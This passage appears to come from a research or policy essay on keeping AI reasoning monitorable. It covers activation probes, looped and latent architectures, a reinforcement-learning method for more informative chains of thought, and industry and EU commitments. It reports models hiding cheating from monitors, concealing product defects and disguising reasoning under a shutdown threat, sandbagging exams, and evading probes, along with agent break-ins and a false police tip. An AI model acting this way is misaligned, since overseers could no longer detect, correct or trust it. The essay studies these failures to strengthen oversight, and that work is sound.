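For years, much of this research aimed to reverse-engineer a model completely. Success would have made activation reading a very strong form of oversight, because an auditor who understood every part of a model could say with some confidence that it had no hidden goal. Both companies now focus mostly on more limited aims.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, had made disappointing progress, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries the simplest method first and judges it by results on a measurable task. Its favourite example is the suppression of test awareness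 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as anything from a sparse autoencoder. The team still treats full reverse-engineering as one of several bets.

Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of the decline of written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. The team has also put a lot of work into investigating incidents such as the break-ins during Claude's hacking exercises, which often means working out what drove the model's decisions.

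These changes are sensible, and they also lower what anyone should expect from activation reading over the next few years. A partial tool can find a problem without showing that there are no others. Nanda has argued elsewhere, in a passage Henry quotes, that interpretability is still worth having "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated" from the other defences. Whether it is independent of CoT monitoring depends on what it needs to work.

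### What activation reading itself depends on

Developers can read their own models' activations, but outsiders need the weights or the developer's permission. For closed models, Henry proposes running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. This could flag a harmful request, because both models receive the same text. It would reveal little about the closed model's intentions, since the smaller model doesn't share them.

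The tools also depend on concepts that people can recognise. Someone has to define the property a probe detects, and a verbalizer can describe activations only in human words. If a model develops a concept with no human counterpart, the closest English description could be fluent but misleading, like a bad paraphrase of o3's private vocabulary.

Probes need labelled examples that resemble the behaviour they are meant to detect, and such examples are scarce for deliberate misbehaviour. Researchers usually produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task or fail a test. A probe trained on these examples may learn to detect a model following an instruction to misbehave, and miss one that misbehaves without being told to. A much smaller mismatch between training examples and real use caused Google's trouble with long prompts.

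Reading activations most resembles CoT monitoring in its weakness under training pressure. Henry cites Bailey and colleagues, who drove a probe's recall to zero when they had access to the probe or control over training. A developer that used a probe's output as part of the reward would be repeating OpenAI's experiment with the chain of thought. *The Promise of White-Box Tools* expresses hope that detectors will become robust enough to use in training, to make models honest as well as to catch dishonesty. That would be valuable, but a company that tried it too early could make its detector useless without noticing.

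One advantage of activations is that they are further removed than written reasoning from anything a grader sees, so accidental pressure on them is probably weaker. It is unlikely to be zero, because repeatedly fixing whatever a probe finds weakens the probe, just as it weakens a CoT monitor.

### Looped models and latent reasoning

The model's architecture matters as well. There is some evidence that verbalizers still work after a model's weights change. The verbalizers that named secret words in 14% to 27% of positions were trained only on the original models, not on the altered copies. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between the activations of an altered model and its original, and recovered the secret word for most of their test models. But the altered models in these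 experiments kept the architecture of the originals, so the results provide little evidence about new architectures.

A looped model still produces activations. If its 20 layers run four times, each token leaves 80 sets of activations instead of 20, and it isn't obvious which to read. Bazzani and Mossing found that a verbalizer trained on one layer sometimes revealed more when they gave it activations from an earlier layer, and that reading many layers together worked about as well or better. By analogy, a probe trained on the second loop may not work on the fourth, and a developer that changed the number of loops would have to test its probes again. This looks like a manageable engineering problem as long as the model still writes text often enough to provide labels.

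Fully latent reasoning would be harder to read. Alfano and colleagues label passages of text, but a thousand latent steps would contain no text to label. A developer could label all the steps together by what the model did afterwards, but that wouldn't show where a plan began. Natural language autoencoders also rely on text. Before reinforcement learning, both copies are trained on summaries of the text preceding each activation, and the best method of reducing false claims compares the description with that text. Without the text, the verbalizer could still learn from reconstruction, but auditors would find it much harder to tell a true description from an invented one.

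Taylor and colleagues call these methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. If latent reasoning arrived soon, these methods would have to take over from written reasoning just as their own training data and checks got worse.

### Which gaps it could fill

Activation reading looks most useful against the losses caused by better pretraining. A model that fails an exam question on purpose, or notices it is being tested, may write nothing about it, but the thought occurs while the model processes ordinary text, and a probe can follow that processing. In Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test, a small but encouraging case, Qwen3-8B invented facts when a tool was broken and didn't admit it, but descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Activation reading could also help when a model's reasoning drifts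 away from plain English, for example by showing whether "watchers" refers to graders in a particular sentence.

Internal activations are a poor substitute for the connected account that a chain of thought can give. The Hugging Face investigators could read an agent's admission that its permission covered only one server, and then follow what it did next. Descriptions of separate activations would have given them thousands of fragments, some false. The weak results on planted hints suggest that activations have so far also been little help in explaining why a model did something.

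Some problems would affect both methods. A developer that trained against all its monitors could make both ineffective, an outsider without access can use neither, and latent reasoning would remove the text that CoT monitors read and activation-reading methods learn from. Even without a shared cause of failure, the benefit of adding the second method depends on which cases it misses. Suppose a CoT monitor misses 40% of known misbehaviour and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 20%. If the probe fails on every case that the CoT monitor misses, the two together still miss 40%.

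## Ways to preserve a weakening condition or prepare for its loss

Monitors that miss different cases can still fail together if they need the same condition. Suppose two monitors both read a model's chain of thought, and each misses 10% of misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the next model stops writing useful reasoning, which would blind both. The expected miss rate is then

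0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, or 20.8%

Nearly all of this comes from the shared failure, so a third monitor of the same kind would lower it only to about 20.1%.

The company would do better to make the shared failure less likely. Cutting its chance from 20% to 10% would lower the expected miss rate to 10.9%. Replacing one of the monitors with an action monitor that doesn't need the reasoning would also help, even if the new monitor missed 40% of cases. The expected miss rate would then be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 11.2%. Doing both would lower it to 7.6%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company should try to preserve readable reasoning while it develops fallbacks such as activation monitoring.

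### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to improve a model's written reasoning with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, although the usual advice is to keep such reasoning out of the training reward. They wanted the chain of thought to contain as much information as possible about what the model does next. To do this, they maximise conditional mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

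To estimate it, the model attempts each prompt several times. The training software then asks how probable each output would have been after each of the sampled chains of thought:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability after all the sampled reasoning)] ÷ length of the output in tokens

Suppose the model makes four attempts. The output of one attempt has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.25, so the top line is ln 0.8 − ln 0.25, or 1.16. If all four chains of thought were empty remarks such as "Let me solve this", the output would be equally probable after each one, and the reward would be zero.

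Two additions make the method safer. The first gives the same reward to all attempts whose reasoning is already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. The second penalizes the model if it starts to produce different outputs after the same reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving its words new private meanings, because the model itself is used to measure how well the reasoning predicts the output.

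Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, trained to reason more briefly, as a developer might do to save money. On difficult science questions, this training had lowered a judge model's score for the completeness and readability of the reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. This is the least impressive of the three results, because simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the method here.

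The second model, with 7 billion parameters, had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B playing a customer-support agent. Its training documents had taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor caught it. The model learned to disguise its reasoning even though the documents contained no examples of this.

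| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Share of that cheating the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Undetected cheating, as a share of all programs | about 85% | about 17% |
| Support replies that denied a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of those denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undetected denials, as a share of replies about defective products | about 34% | about 2% |

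The programming model's reasoning became more than four times as long, but length explains little of the gain. When the researchers rewarded length alone, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

The method also helped an undamaged model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the model's reply would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose from 64% to 75%, even though the reasoning became shorter. The accuracy of a probe reading activations also rose, from 71% to 80%.

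### Could the repair backfire?

Baker and colleagues' experiment with penalties is a good reason to distrust any reward that depends on reasoning text. Anwar and colleagues avoid the most direct version of this problem because their training uses no monitor that the model could learn to evade. They acknowledge that this is not a guarantee. A model might still learn to write reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to hide things when it matters.

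Some of the improvement came from changes in what the models did. The programming model improved mostly because it wrote different reasoning that led to correct programs. This change is welcome, but it is weaker evidence that a model determined to cheat would now reveal its plan. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

The method also does not reward a model for admitting that it failed on purpose if the model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, whatever it has written, because every chain of thought then predicts that answer equally well. Sandbagging on exam questions, which GPT-6 Astra could hide almost completely, may often follow this pattern. The method does not make strange wording easier to read either. The penalty discourages new private meanings, but a word such as o3's "watchers" could keep a meaning it had acquired earlier.

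A developer using this method could still put indirect pressure on the reasoning by training several versions and releasing the one with the best monitorability score, which would select for whatever satisfied that test. It would therefore need a second set of monitors not used in the choice. It would also need to check that the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, which Anwar and colleagues leave to future work. The results justify trying the method on a leading model, with an untreated copy for comparison, but not yet relying on it.

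### What companies have promised

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the same main title as the 2025 position paper. It recommends that developers:

- develop monitorability tests, and report the results in the documents they publish with new models, as appropriate;
- prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal;
- prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, all else equal, until interpretability gives similar insight;
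- use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

These norms are not binding, and the brief says that other considerations may override several of them. For example, process supervision, which rewards a model for individual steps of its reasoning, might improve safety but make monitoring harder. Outsiders can easily check whether a company publishes test results, but they have little chance of checking whether it trained the reasoning to look nice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both did so by accident without noticing at the time. The brief also does not recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because this could create pressure to tidy it.

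OpenAI made a firmer promise in Astra's system card, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The promise commits only OpenAI, which did not state the limit or what would count as a new way, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had broken it with a future model.

A checkable commitment to keep a model's reasoning monitorable would name the tests, the monitor, the amount of reasoning and the lowest acceptable score. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release a model if a specified monitor, reading only the model's reasoning, caught less than 80% of sabotage on a fixed set of tasks. An outside evaluator with access to the raw reasoning could then run the test.

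### A shared standard or a cap on serial depth

Several people have asked for commitments that cover more than one company. After the reports about Astra's architecture, the safety researcher Jasmine Wang called for a standard among developers to avoid latent reasoning. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argued that developers should agree on acceptable limits for monitorability. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also wanted an industry-wide standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications and political will.

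A standard would need to measure both what a model usually does and what it can do, because a model that writes out its reasoning by default could do so less after a change in training. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Argon might therefore pass a test of its ordinary behaviour but fail a test of whether it can evade a monitor.

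A cap on serial depth would avoid this problem, because developers can calculate depth from a model's design without relying on its behaviour. The level of the cap would matter a great deal, since a cap at the current maximum would still allow large increases. Redwood Research found no open-weight model with a depth above about 17,000 steps. Under a cap of 17,000, the developer of the 40-layer model in the earlier example could run its middle 20 layers nine times, which would raise its depth fivefold, from 3,280 to 16,400.

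A tighter cap could limit depth to twice that of GPT-4, which would roughly match Pachocki's description of OpenAI's current models. But outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, so they would need the companies' private designs to check compliance with the cap. An inspector would also need to see how the system runs, because saved activations could carry hidden reasoning from one session to the next.

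Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts wanted to know how the Astra model managed so much with less visible thinking. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares this problem with company accounts. Investors can rely on audited financial statements instead of arguing about a company's finances on social media, but no equivalent audit was available in the dispute over Astra. Ball wants legislation that lets independent experts examine such design decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

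### Why a company might not keep its side

Readable reasoning helps a company find bugs, catch cheating and investigate accidents, and customers may avoid an agent that nobody can supervise. It also benefits people outside the company, who learn from the evidence about how models go wrong and face less danger from undetected failures. But only the company gives up computing power or capability to keep the reasoning readable.

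Suppose four companies each have to decide whether to forgo a more efficient but less readable design. Forgoing it costs a company 5 units of profit and gives each of the four, itself included, 3 units of benefit from greater safety. If all four forgo it, each gains 4 × 3 − 5 = 7. If only one adopts it, that company gains 3 × 3 = 9 and the others gain 9 − 5 = 4 each. Each company does better by adopting the design whatever the others do, but if all four adopt it, they gain nothing.

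The result depends on how much each company gives up by keeping its models' reasoning readable. If the efficient design saved only 2 units, each company would keep the reasoning readable out of self-interest. Research that reduces the loss, including work on cheaper monitoring, therefore makes any agreement easier to keep. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward reduced performance only slightly, while giving up looped layers could reduce it much more.

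Companies also react to what they think their rivals are doing. If a company wrongly believes that a competitor has abandoned readable reasoning, it has less reason to keep its own models' reasoning readable. When Pachocki responded to the reports about Astra, he said he wanted to prevent such a race. His reassurance would have been stronger if an outside inspector had been able to confirm it.

An agreement between companies not to use a cheaper or more capable design could remove each company's temptation to adopt it, but could also violate American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement would limit how the companies compete, and a safety motive may not be enough to make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' public-safety defense of their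 ban on competitive bidding.

Companies would probably face less legal risk if they agreed on how to measure monitorability than if they agreed on what to build, because each would remain free to choose its own design. They can also make public commitments independently, but these are easier to abandon, and a company that keeps its commitment has no assurance that the others will keep theirs. A law that imposed the same duty on every company would largely avoid both problems.

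### Reporting duties and evidence

The European Union has gone furthest towards such a duty with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter covers the models that pose the most serious risks. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show it some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter call the code voluntary in a statement on the same site.

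ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safety measures a company can use under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must send a Model Report on safety and security to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before they put a model on the market. According to Constantin, the code turns the 2025 position paper's request to evaluate and report monitorability into a regulatory filing.

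Other parts of the code could make the filing more useful. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the safety chapter, signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safety measures work. A company that relied on CoT monitoring would then have to ask whether a new model had weakened it. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that companies must state in the Model Report how they intend the model to operate, so a regulator can compare the model's behaviour with that description.

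Reporting a decline doesn't stop it, so the Commission's enforcement powers matter more here. They began to apply on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them. An official with access to a model could check the company's depth calculation or repeat its monitorability tests. The AI Office would still need staff who could do this, and it would have to decide how much decline is too much.

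American state laws deal more with what happens after an accident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could therefore report a break-in on time but have kept none of the model's reasoning for anyone to examine. Requiring developers to keep raw reasoning, action logs and the version of the model involved would be useful whatever architecture they chose, though it would not help investigators read reasoning that was never in a readable form.

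In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that companies must not gain capability by giving up the ability to scrutinise their systems. They begin with the year's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

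The Hugging Face investigation shows why written reasoning matters for accountability. With only a log of the agents' commands, investigators would have found it harder to tell recklessness from a mistake and to work out what OpenAI should have noticed. This is a good reason to require companies to keep some reliable means of scrutiny, but it doesn't show that it has to be a written chain of thought.

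### The case against freezing an architecture by rule

A rule that allowed only ordinary transformers would be simple, but it might have drawbacks without doing much to keep models easy to monitor. Better pretraining, drifting vocabulary and training that teaches concealment can all weaken monitoring without any change in architecture, so a company could obey the rule and still release a model that was very hard to monitor.

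Such a rule could also forbid harmless designs, such as a model that uses looping to save memory without adding depth. Regulators would have to define which forms of recurrence the rule covers, and companies would have a reason to look for designs just outside the definition. If the rule applied only in some countries, developers elsewhere could gain an advantage by using the forbidden design.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considers the chain of thought too fragile for long-term safety and thinks coordinating everyone around it is a very poor strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Shavit is right about the present, since no other method yet gives a comparable account of a model's plans. But Achiam's objection is a strong argument against writing a permanent rule around readable reasoning.

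Instead of limiting architecture, regulators could require models to remain sufficiently monitorable and let companies choose how to build them. This rule would also cover monitorability lost through pretraining, and it would allow for a future method of reading activations that worked better than reading text. But it would rely on tests, which models can recognise and respond to by changing how much they reveal. A limit on architecture is cruder but harder for a model to game.

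The case for a direct limit is strongest for full latent reasoning, which puts no fixed bound on hidden computation. A temporary ban on it would still let companies improve ordinary transformers and use a small amount of looping. The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. A legal ban would need a more precise end point, such as when an activation monitor catches at least as much misbehaviour as a chain-of-thought monitor on tests that neither the developer nor the model has seen.
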